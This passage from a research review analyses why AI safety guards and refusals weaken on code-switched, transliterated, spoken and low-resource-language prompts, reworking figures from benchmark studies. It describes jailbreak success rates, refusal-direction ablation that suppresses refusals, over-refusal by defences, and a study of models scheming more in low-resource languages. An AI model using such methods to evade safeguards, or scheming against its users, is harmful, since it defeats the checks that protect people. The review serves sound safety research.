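| MD-Judge | 92.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that code-switching significantly reduces performance, which is true in comparison with English. But three of the four guards did at least as well on mixed prompts as on prompts written entirely in another language, perhaps because the mixed prompts contain some English. Their benchmark shows that guards perform worse in languages other than English and that mixing languages reduces performance very little further.

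The best scores also call for some caution. On a different dataset, Aegis-Defensive wrongly flagged many harmless prompts in low-resource languages. A guard that tends to flag anything unfamiliar will do well on a test made up entirely of harmful prompts, but it will also flag harmless prompts from people who code-switch.

Two years later, Kabir and colleagues found similar results for mixed-language prompts and worse results for transliterated ones. The table shows the share of harmful or offensive Bangla prompts that each guard classified as safe.

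| Passed as safe | Bengali script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

Mixing languages added only two or three percentage points to miss rates. Transliteration roughly doubled the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard, both designed for multiple languages, while Llama Guard 3's fell slightly but stayed above half. *BanglaShield* also used six general-purpose models as classifiers on its full test, where they passed 47.0% of unsafe prompts in Bengali script, 49.1% of mixed ones and 63.4% of transliterated ones. The paper opens with an atypical example, a prompt that all six models flagged in Bengali script but five passed when it was mixed.

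An automatic procedure created the mixed Bangla by swapping in words from another language, without following the grammar of real code-switching. Natural mixed text could be easier for a guard to handle, because it resembles what people post online, or harder, because it contains more slang.

### Spoken prompts

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine models that take speech directly as input. They gave the models 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech, using English, French, German, Italian and Spanish separately and then in all ten possible pairs. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into refusals, irrelevant answers and harmful compliance.

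| Average of nine models | Refused | Irrelevant | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language made almost no difference, but mixing two other languages had a clearer effect. Two of the safest models had large relative increases, GPT-4o from 6.8% to 16.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2.7% to 7.9%. The rate for one model, SALMoNN, fell from 24.8% to 10.7%.

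However, the one-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest compliance rate of the five languages, so its absence from the mixed pairs could account for part of the increase that Ceccatelli and colleagues attribute to mixing. If no English request had succeeded, the other four languages would have averaged 20.5%, almost the same as the 20.9% for mixed pairs. The evidence for a fall in refusals is stronger. Even if the models had refused every English request, refusals in the other four languages would have averaged 76.9%, still 7 points above the figure for mixed pairs. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and human annotators also supports this finding, since they rarely confused a refusal with compliance and disagreed mostly about whether a reply was harmful or just irrelevant.

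Models answered 70.9% of harmless requests written in one language but 55.7% of those that mixed two non-English languages, and irrelevant replies more than tripled. Compliance with harmful requests built the same way didn't fall, as it should have if poor comprehension alone explained the pattern.

Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried a defence that instructed each model to reconstruct the request in English and check its intent before answering. Averaged over the nine models, the refusal rate rose by 8 percentage points for harmful requests and by 33 points, to 59%, for harmless ones. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones in subject, so over-refusal in everyday use would be lower. Even so, this is a very bad trade for people who normally mix languages when they talk.

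### Why mixing might weaken refusals

Gupta and colleagues attribute the weakness to "lexical dilution", meaning that the words a model or filter relies on to recognise harm have less influence when they are scattered among several languages. They present this as established, but their survey contains no experiment that tests it.

Banerjee and colleagues come closest to testing the idea. They used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each word of the input contributed to the output, and ranked the words of each prompt by that contribution. For a word *w*, they measured the change as

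$$\Delta(w) = \frac{1}{\text{rank of } w \text{ in English}} - \frac{1}{\text{rank of } w \text{ in the mixed prompt}}$$

A word that drops from first place to fourth has a change of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. When the English prompt got a harmless reply and the mixed prompt got a harmful reply, the words that signalled harm tended to lose importance.

This fits the dilution theory but does not show that dilution causes the failures. The method measures a word's influence on the reply the model wrote, and one reply was harmless while the other was harmful. The words may have less influence because the model is already complying. To establish the cause, researchers would need to restore the influence of those words inside the model and see whether it then refuses.

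There is also some indirect evidence. When Ceccatelli and colleagues added nonsense words to their recordings but kept every original word, average compliance rose from 18.4% to between 20.3% and 24.6%, depending on how many they added. Disturbing the context can evidently weaken a refusal even when all the telltale words are present. But the Bangla guards barely got worse when about 40% of the words changed language, which doesn't fit well with a theory that depends heavily on keywords. Transliteration changes the form of every word and had a larger effect, as the theory would predict, but that would probably also happen if the guards simply couldn't read the text.

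Ifebi and colleagues propose a different cause: a model internally identifies a prompt's language and processes the text accordingly, and mixing languages disrupts this step. They infer this because code-switching works about as well in some low-resource languages as in better-resourced ones. Their published measurements of the models' activations cover only plain translation, so this explanation is untested for mixed prompts. The large share of English in those prompts would produce the same pattern without any disruption.

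The remaining explanation is that safety data contains little or no mixed text, so models and guards never learn to refuse requests written in it. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend adding harmful mixed prompts to safety training. The speech results are compatible with this explanation, since most safety data is in English and pairs that included English did about as well as single languages. But none of these studies compares models whose safety data differs only in whether it includes mixed text.

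The closest example is a small classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained on Bangla prompts in all three forms. It wrongly labelled at most 1% of the unsafe test prompts in each form as safe. Its test prompts came from the same sources as its training data, and over four-fifths of the harmless ones were customer-service complaints generated from product reviews, so a classifier could do well largely by learning to recognise complaints about purchases.

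## The view that safety examples are missing in these languages

The simplest explanation for these failures is that the model saw too few examples of refusals in those languages. What it learns from English examples partly carries over, but Wang and colleagues concluded from their XSafety results that developers still need to work on safety directly in other languages.

There is good evidence that the models could understand the requests. In the MultiJail tests by Deng and colleagues, only 6.7% of ChatGPT's replies and 6.4% of GPT-4's in the three low-resource languages were irrelevant or unnatural. If a model can understand a request in Swahili and already refuses it in English, a modest number of Swahili examples might be enough to teach it to refuse in Swahili too. That would help developers, who can't quickly obtain billions of words of new Javanese text for pretraining but can have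 a model write a few hundred safety examples at very little cost.

### How much of the safety data is in English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 openly available safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 were only in English, 10 were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The other 16 combined English with at least one other language. One machine-translated dataset covered 106 languages, but the remaining 143 datasets covered just 31 between them. Across all languages, 112 of the datasets were for evaluation, and only six consisted of good responses written to train models.

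Safety research papers are similarly concentrated on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 300 papers and discarded 28% as off-topic. In 2024, 118 papers dealt only with English and 35 dealt with other languages. Even Chinese received about a tenth as much attention as English.

Neither count measures what companies train on, which they seldom publish. Yong and colleagues also looked at the published reports for 24 leading models and found that only five described multilingual safety training. Some of the other companies may have done such training without mentioning it.

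The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI companies, should know more about what safety training covers. In July 2026 it published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. The Forum stated there that safety training rarely occurs outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages, but it gave no figures. It also said it was unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the classifiers that companies run alongside them, or both. If the classifiers cause much of the problem, new training examples for the main model will solve only part of it.

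Meta has been unusually explicit about which languages its safety tuning covered. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists eight supported languages and states that Meta did not tune the models for safety in any others, although the pretraining data included more than eight. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested two of these models on harmful prompts in twelve European languages, six of which are on Meta's list. Two guard models judged the replies, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed.

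| Harmful answers | Six supported languages | Six other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 1.6% | 4.4% |

The first row is weaker support for the view than it looks, because the unsupported languages also have less text on the web. Polish isn't on Meta's list but has more web text than most of the unsupported languages, and the smaller model gave harmful answers in it only 2.3% of the time, less often than in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese. The larger model also did much better in the unsupported languages, presumably without much more safety data in them. In some models, refusal evidently transfers to languages with few or no safety examples.

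Languages that lack safety examples usually lack pretraining text as well, so comparing languages can't show which shortage matters more. A better test is to add safety examples to a model's training data and see what changes.

### Self-Defence

Developers who want to add such examples seldom find any in the target language. To measure how strongly models prefer safe responses to unsafe ones in several languages, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) had to machine-translate English preference pairs for *MPO*. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Southeast Asia, found no suitable data on the region's cultures and languages, so it used language models to generate and label the data. Yong and colleagues propose extending Constitutional AI to produce safety data in more languages.

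In 2023, Deng and colleagues tried to close this gap with Self-Defence, in which a model expands and translates a set of English examples for its own fine-tuning. The responses to harmful requests explain why the requests are inappropriate. The data also includes ordinary examples to keep the model from treating everything as a safety problem. Deng and colleagues instructed the model to vary the topic and tone of new examples and not to begin every explanation with the same words.

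In the trial, ChatGPT was trained for three passes on 50 examples in English and the same 50 in each of nine other languages. Only 30% of the examples had unsafe requests, so each language had just 15 showing how to handle one. After training, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers across the nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. When requests included the English jailbreak instruction, the rate fell from 80.92% to 60.00%.

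The first of these results is the best evidence for the view. Fifteen short examples can't teach a model much Swahili, so the training must have used abilities the model already had. But fifteen examples can't cover the 18 kinds of harm in MultiJail either, so the model also generalised from a few topics to many others. It may have generalised across languages too. The experiment doesn't show that the translations were necessary, because Deng and colleagues did not fine-tune a second copy of ChatGPT on English examples alone.

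They varied the share of training examples with unsafe requests and tested each version on 30 MultiJail prompts per language. They also measured usefulness as average accuracy on two multilingual tests, XNLI and X-CSQA. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and X-CSQA consists of commonsense questions.

| Share with unsafe requests | Safe replies, request alone | Safe replies, with jailbreak instruction | Usefulness |
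|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

As the share of unsafe requests in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the model's usefulness fell by about a quarter. Most of the loss was on XNLI, where accuracy dropped from 40% to 23%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%, so the model trained only on unsafe requests was probably declining some questions or explaining itself instead of choosing an answer. Deng and colleagues suspect that the training responses lacked detail, since most only refused and gave a brief reason. They recommend more detailed responses that also try to dissuade the user. They did not test whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, the kind it is most likely to refuse by mistake.

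The jailbreak column raises doubts about the headline result. In this sample, the 30% mix, the same proportion as in the main trial, did no better against the jailbreak instruction than training with no safety examples. The sample was small, at thirty prompts per language, and may have been unrepresentative. Still, fine-tuning of any sort may have made ChatGPT less inclined to follow the jailbreak instruction, which could explain much of the fall from 80.92% to 60.00%. The 70% mix doubled the share of safe replies with almost no further loss of average usefulness, so 30% may have been too low.

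Self-Defence used only good responses, so it doesn't show whether model-written preference pairs would work, since those also need a rejected response that is convincingly harmful in the target language. Krasnodębska and colleagues have since trained models on such pairs. Deng and colleagues tested only languages that were in the training data, so their results don't show what would happen in others, such as Tamil or Yoruba. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses this by training on four languages and testing on ten. The trial used a ChatGPT model from June 2023, and a newer model that already refuses more reliably in these languages might have less to gain.

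### SeaLLM-v2

As a second piece of evidence, Deng and colleagues tested SeaLLM-v2, a 7-billion-parameter model built for Southeast Asian languages, on MultiJail. It gave fewer unsafe answers than ChatGPT or GPT-4 in Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese. They took this as proof that including more languages in safety tuning makes models safer in those languages.

| Unsafe answers | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | SeaLLM-v2 |
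|---|---|---|---|
| Thai and Vietnamese | 13.0% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Javanese | 8.6% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| Chinese | 2.2% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Other five languages | 11.0% | 5.8% | 18.5% |

It is impressive that such a small model could match GPT-4 in Thai and Vietnamese, although its lead there amounts to only 8 answers out of 630. The difficulty is deciding what to credit. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SeaLLMs*, a team that included three of the four researchers behind MultiJail, describe a long series of changes to an existing model, Mistral-7B:

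- They added vocabulary for the region's languages. Thai text had taken 4.3 times as many tokens as its English equivalent in the Llama 2 vocabulary, and the additions cut this to about 1.6.
- They continued pretraining on text in those languages.
- They fine-tuned the model on instructions in several languages. Models had written some of the responses, and native speakers then checked and corrected them. The team collected the safety examples by hand, on subjects that are culturally or legally sensitive in each country.
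- They had the model choose between pairs of its own responses according to written criteria, discarded any pair where its choice changed when the order was swapped, and used the rest for DPO.

SeaLLM-v2 therefore gained both more knowledge of the languages and more safety data, so the improvement could come from either or from the combination. The improvement also does not show that model-written safety examples are good enough, because people gathered the local ones.

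The results for individual languages don't closely match the training either. SeaLLM-v2 did better than the two larger models in Javanese, which Deng and colleagues count as covered but which is not among the ten languages that Nguyen and colleagues list. This may be transfer from Indonesian and Malay, two related languages that are on the list. Chinese is on the list too, but SeaLLM-v2 had twice GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers in it. In the five other languages, its average was worse than that of either ChatGPT or GPT-4, so whatever it had gained did not spread far. In two of the five, both low-resource, about 60% of its replies were invalid, and it's hard to see how safety examples alone would help a model that can barely answer in a language.

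### What the view predicts

According to Lemofouet and colleagues, methods that rely on better data share the premise that safety depends mainly on how well the training data covers local language and local ideas of harm. If this is right, adding good safety data in a language should close most of its safety gap with English, even if the developer changes nothing else. The model would still be open to jailbreaks that also work in English, but attackers would no longer gain much by switching languages.

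If the problem is missing safety examples, 500 good ones should help about as much in Javanese as in Italian, provided the model can follow requests in both languages. The amount of pretraining text in each should matter little. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found little to no improvement from training in low-resource languages, which counts against this view.

The view also implies that examples in the target language should help more than extra examples in English, but the evidence conflicts even within one study. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained versions of the two Llama models that other developers had already modified to remove refusals. Training on English pairs alone led to a lower average rate of harmful answers than training on pairs in twelve languages for the smaller model, but a much higher rate for the larger one.

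## The view that the model knows these languages too poorly to be trained in them

*The Language Barrier* attributes safety failures in low-resource languages to pretraining. On this account, a model that has seen too little text in a language gains little from safety training in it, even when the training data contains as much text in that language as in English. If so, developers would do better to collect ordinary text in the language before producing many refusal examples.

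### Harmful answers and irrelevant ones

Shen and colleagues began with GPT-4. They used NLLB-1.3B, a small open translation model, to put AdvBench prompts into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and to translate the replies back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the replies. A reply was harmless if it recognised the harm and refused, harmful if it engaged with the request, and irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the point. These counts give two rates:

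$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}$$

$$\text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all replies}}$$

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant replies, so it measures how often the model complies with requests it seems to have understood. The following rate measures how often the model understands requests. Most attack success rates combine compliance and understanding in one number.

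GPT-4's harmful rate averaged under 1% in the high-resource languages and 30% in the low-resource ones, while its following rate fell from nearly 100% to 74%. (The paper's introduction gives 35% and 80% for the low-resource languages, which don't match its own figures for individual languages.) Multiplying 30% by 74% shows that about 22% of all low-resource prompts got a harmful answer.

Shen and colleagues take the irrelevant replies as a sign that GPT-4 follows instructions poorly in these languages, but translation errors probably caused some of them. They found 21% of GPT-4's replies in Javanese irrelevant. Deng and colleagues, who used human translators, found only 6.4% irrelevant across their low-resource languages. Javanese was the only low-resource language that both studies tested.

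### Safety training in ten languages

To test whether safety training could close the gap, Shen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been pretrained but not safety-trained. Their data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between pairs of responses. They used NLLB-1.3B to translate it from English into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, so every language had the same examples.

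They fine-tuned the model on harmful prompts with good responses in all ten languages. Then they trained a single reward model on the translated preference pairs and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they tested Llama-2-chat, Meta's safety-trained version. The table shows harmful rates and how far they fell, in percentage points, from the untrained model's.

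| | High-resource | Reduction | Low-resource | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | | 80.4% | |
| Fine-tuning | 57.4% | 20.0 | 70.6% | 9.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 11.4 | 78.0% | 2.4 |
| Llama-2-chat | 35.6% | 41.8 | 57.0% | 23.4 |

The paper reports reductions of 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points for high-resource languages, each 3 points too large. Shen and colleagues appear to have subtracted from 80.4, the starting rate for low-resource languages. With the correct figures, fine-tuning still helped about twice as much in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones.

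They conclude that the scarcity of low-resource languages in pretraining possibly causes the gap. Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in both tiers, so the gap appeared only during that training. The safety data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of examples can't have caused it. Fine-tuning on English alone cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%, but fine-tuning on one of the low-resource languages alone barely changed the rate in that language, which went from 74% to 75%.

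The Llama-2-chat figures shouldn't count as evidence for this view. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, repeats them as reductions of about 45% and 20% and attributes them to safety training that favours high-resource languages. That explanation fits the figures equally well, because Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered. Only the experiment with balanced data is evidence about whether the problem lies in the safety examples or the pretraining text.

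### Other reasons the training could have failed

Only the English examples had not been machine-translated, and English improved far more than any other language. After fine-tuning in all ten languages, the harmful rate fell by 34 points in English, by an average of 16.5 points in the other four high-resource languages, and by an average of 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. Leaving English out shrinks the high-resource languages' advantage over the low-resource ones from 10.2 points to 6.7.

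English is also the language Llama 2 knows best, so this doesn't prove that translation was the cause. But a small translation model presumably writes worse Igbo than Spanish, and garbled examples could account for some or all of the remaining difference. Shen and colleagues acknowledge noise from translation, but only as a problem for their measurements, not for the training.

The reinforcement learning results are even weaker evidence for this view. The reward model picked the better response 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance. An extra training technique raised the low-resource figure only to 49.9%. A model can't learn to refuse from scores that are close to random. Shen and colleagues also attribute the reward model's failure to limited pretraining, but translation that blurred the difference between the two responses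 would have the same effect. Reinforcement learning also made the fine-tuned model worse by 8.6 points in high-resource languages and 7.4 in low-resource ones, so the method had a problem even in languages the model knew well.

Another problem is that the judge, GPT-4, may have overcounted harmful answers. In English, Llama-2-chat had a harmful rate of 30% and a following rate of 89%, so it gave harmful answers to about 27% of plain AdvBench prompts. *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), which used a guard model as the judge, reports 0.6% for a Llama 2 model of the same size. Shen and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 defined a harmful reply as one that "engages with the request on-topic", and GPT-4 may have applied this to refusals that discussed the request. Shen and colleagues had no budget for a careful human check. The comparison between tiers would still hold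 if GPT-4 made this mistake equally often in every language, but nobody has shown that it did.

Finally, Llama 2 dates from 2023 and handled these languages poorly. Even after fine-tuning, only 28% of its low-resource replies were relevant. Such a model plausibly can't learn much from safety examples in Igbo, but a stronger one might. Self-Defence lowered ChatGPT's unsafe rate with just 15 safety examples per language. How far the argument applies probably depends on the model as much as on the language.

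### Giving a model more of the language

If scarce pretraining text is the cause, giving a model more text in low-resource languages and then repeating the same safety training should narrow the gap. Shen and colleagues tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual translation data.

| After the same fine-tuning | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
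| Llama 2, harmful rate | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| ALMA, harmful rate | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 |

ALMA did 2.4 points better in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not narrow. Its following rate rose by 1.6 points in low-resource languages and 2.2 in high-resource ones. Shen and colleagues read this as evidence that multilingual pretraining helps, and perhaps it does help a little everywhere, but the result doesn't support the claim that scarce text explains why some languages lag. It doesn't refute the claim either, because Shen and colleagues say that ALMA's data included low-resource languages but not whether these were the five they tested.

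*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) offers later, less direct evidence. It found that models scored higher for scheming (roughly, covertly pursuing goals their users wouldn't approve of) in low-resource languages. The paper suggests limited pretraining data in those languages as a reason. But scarce safety data could explain the pattern equally well, and the paper acknowledges that translation errors in the instructions may have contributed.

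Work on toxicity detection fits the view somewhat better. Lemofouet and colleagues report that, for most low-resource languages, translating a text into English and then classifying it works better than using a multilingual classifier. This suggests that the classifiers can recognize toxic content but process the original languages too poorly to detect it there, although a multilingual classifier would also do badly if it had too few training examples in those languages.

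A model that knows a language better isn't reliably safer in it. *IndoSafety* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesian and several local languages, found that Sailor2, a model built specifically for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers more often than any other model in the comparison. Adapting it to these languages may have weakened refusals the original model had learned. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a small Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on harmless Portuguese data complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese as before.

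A study that compares an ordinary model with a language-adapted one may measure two opposite effects at once, better comprehension and weaker refusals. *BYOL* (2026), a method for adapting models to low-resource languages, preserves some of the original model's English safety behaviour by merging models. Its developers doubt that merging alone can guarantee safety in other languages, and call for safety data that covers each language and its local norms.

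In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Shin and Hwang report a result that is harder to reconcile with a strict pretraining bottleneck. They started with models fine-tuned on instructions in particular low-resource languages, then replaced some of each model's layers with layers from a model fine-tuned for safety in English, or blended the two sets of layers. With no further training, the combined models gave fewer harmful answers on MultiJail and did about as well as before on general tests.

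The swap added no text in the low-resource language, so the models' existing ability in it must have been enough for safety behaviour learned in English to work. However, MultiJail includes no language as low-resource as Kamba, one of the five in the Llama 2 experiment, so poor language ability could still be the bottleneck for the lowest-resource languages.

Measurements inside models don't closely track the amount of text either. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless English prompts reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The share was under 10% in almost every case, as one would expect if the models barely knew these languages.

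But Twi, which has far less text online than Swahili, had the highest figure of the four languages in two of the three models with detailed results, and the second highest in the other. Most of the figures are so close to zero that their order could be partly noise. Even so, they give little reason to think that the amount of pretraining text mainly determines how well safety transfers.

### When a model looks safe because it can't answer

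Poor comprehension can also hide a safety problem, as it did for Vicuna on MultiJail. The share of all prompts that get a harmful answer depends on both of the rates that Shen and colleagues measured:

$$\text{harmful share} = \text{harmful rate} \times \text{following rate}$$

Applying this to their figures for each language and then averaging gives a very different picture from the harmful rate alone.

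| Harmful share of all prompts | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 25% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning | 22% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22% | 18% |
| Llama-2-chat | 32% | 21% |

By this count, low-resource languages are safer in every row. Llama-2-chat complied with a larger proportion of the low-resource requests it understood, but it understood only 37% of low-resource requests, compared with 91% of high-resource ones. Fine-tuning lowered the low-resource harmful rate by almost 10 points but left the harmful share at 20%, because the model also gave relevant replies slightly more often. The judge's doubtful classification of refusals also affects these figures, but the same calculation would apply with a better judge.

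Small language models show the effect more clearly. Yi and colleagues tested 13 models with under 4 billion parameters. Three of them, TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama, were the worst at refusing English requests, giving harmful answers to between 21% and 64% of them. With translated requests, their rates fell to between 7.5% and 20%. The rates for Phi-3.5 and the largest Qwen model rose from around 1% in English to 26% and 21% respectively.

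The replies show that the three weak models only appeared to improve. They often produced meaningless phrases unrelated to the request, which the judge classified as harmless, but they had not started to refuse. Translation thus made models look less safe if they could read the prompts and safer if they couldn't.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They put 70 harmful questions to 59 small models in English and six other languages, two in each tier. Averaging their results by how many languages each model officially supports gives these rates of harmful answers:

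| | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 models that support only English | 52% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| 17 models that support eight or more languages | 19% | 20% | 18% | 5% |

Models that comply with half of all harmful requests in English are very unlikely to have learned to refuse them in Bengali and Swahili. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that attacks in these languages fail because of a "capability deficit", meaning that the models can't write coherent text in them. They also suggest that models marketed as English-only have picked up enough Chinese and Italian from pretraining to understand and answer harmful requests.

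This explanation is probably right for the English-only models, although irrelevant replies were not counted to confirm it. It may be incomplete for the others. All five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had a rate of exactly zero in Bengali, even though their developers list well over 100 supported languages for each family. The classifier that judged the replies, a version of Llama 2, may have failed to recognise harmful answers in Bengali.

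A badly written prompt can make an attack fail, just as a model's poor grasp of the language can. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested five commercial chatbots with multi-turn conversations in four African languages. The average success rate rose from 59.8% with automated prompts to 75.8% when native speakers held the conversations. They conclude that poor translation had been limiting the attacks. Native speakers can also adjust to the chatbot's replies, so better wording may not account for the whole difference. The improvement ranged from 1 to 20 percentage points by language, so an automated test can be nearly accurate in one low-resource language and greatly understate the risk in another.

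*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* counts invalid replies as successful attacks, and attributes some of the high rates it reports in low-resource languages to them. The small-model studies count such replies as failed attacks, so the same garbled Swahili would lower the attack success rate in those studies and raise it in this one. *IndoSafety* excluded two models from its evaluation because their responses were too poor to assess.

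A developer who sees a low attack success rate in Swahili therefore needs to know how many of the replies were relevant, and whether the model can answer harmless requests in Swahili. If it can't, the rate is likely to rise as the model's Swahili improves. This complicates the advice to put pretraining first, because more text could make the model better at carrying out harmful requests before it has learned to refuse them. Safety examples need to come with the text rather than years later. Lemofouet and colleagues, for example, describe the Tibetan Foundation Dataset as supplying Tibetan data for every stage from pretraining to safety training.

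## The view that the model recognises the harm but does not refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) point out in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the two failures look the same in the model's output. They argue that many failures in low-resource languages are of the second kind. If so, developers may need little new text and few new refusals in each language, because a handful of examples could connect what the model already detects to the refusals it already gives in English.

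To test this, researchers have to look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt.

### The refusal direction

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that, in English, a single direction in this space largely controls whether a model refuses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, set out how to compute it. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer and one position near the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

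$$\mathbf{r} = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first entry. A prompt's score is how far it lies in that direction. A new prompt at (4, 7) would score 4, close to the harmful average of 5.

Every layer and position yields a candidate direction, which the researchers remove by subtracting each activation's component along it. They keep the direction whose removal most reduces the model's tendency to start replies with typical refusal words, such as "Sorry". Removing this direction suppresses refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless prompts.

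A direction computed this way could represent harm or the decision to refuse, since in English the harmful prompts are mostly the ones the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in English models. They found a signal for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the markers that follow it. A model could have either signal without the other, so it is at least possible for a model to recognise harm and not refuse.

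Wang and colleagues translated the English prompts used by Arditi and colleagues into 13 languages to create the PolyRefuse dataset. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in nearly every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, generally raising compliance to around 90% or more. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The models therefore seem to use one refusal mechanism across many languages, which leaves the question of why it so often fails outside English.

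Wang and colleagues answer that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in other languages, so the signal reaching the refusal mechanism is weaker. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. Prompts that got past refusal lay between the two groups.

| Silhouette score | English | German, Thai and Chinese, average | One low-resource language |
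|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English is the best separated in all three models, but the other languages' results don't fit the explanation well. In Llama and Qwen, the low-resource language was better separated than German, Thai or Chinese, yet the two models complied with 83% and 74% of its harmful prompts, compared with 3.5% to 21% for the other three languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the high separation scores to how tightly the harmful prompts in that language cluster. They may be right, but if tight clustering can raise the score, the score is poor evidence that weak separation causes the failures.

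Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a more orderly pattern in a larger Qwen2.5 model, where the score fell from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and to under 0.09 in three languages with fewer resources. One of those three, the low-resource language in the table above, had scored 0.29 in the smaller Qwen model.

### Can the harm be read from the activations?

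In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues looked for the harm signal more directly. They paired each of their 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same length and sentence structure. For each language, they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses one flat boundary to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

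In the top three of their four resource tiers, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in all three models. In the lowest tier it declined, and for two of the five languages it approached chance in the late layers. Refusals began to fail one tier sooner, in the mid-low tier of Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. Ifebi and colleagues call this "subthreshold activation", meaning that the model encodes the harm but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to trigger a refusal.

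A probe can show that activations differ without showing that the model uses the difference. Each harmless prompt was made by replacing the harmful phrase, so a probe trained in Turkish could succeed by learning which Turkish words tend to appear in harmful prompts. The tier average also hides the results for one of the four mid-low languages, which had much poorer separation than the others in all three models and unusually high attack success. Poor comprehension would explain those results at least as well as the view that the model recognises the harm but does not refuse.

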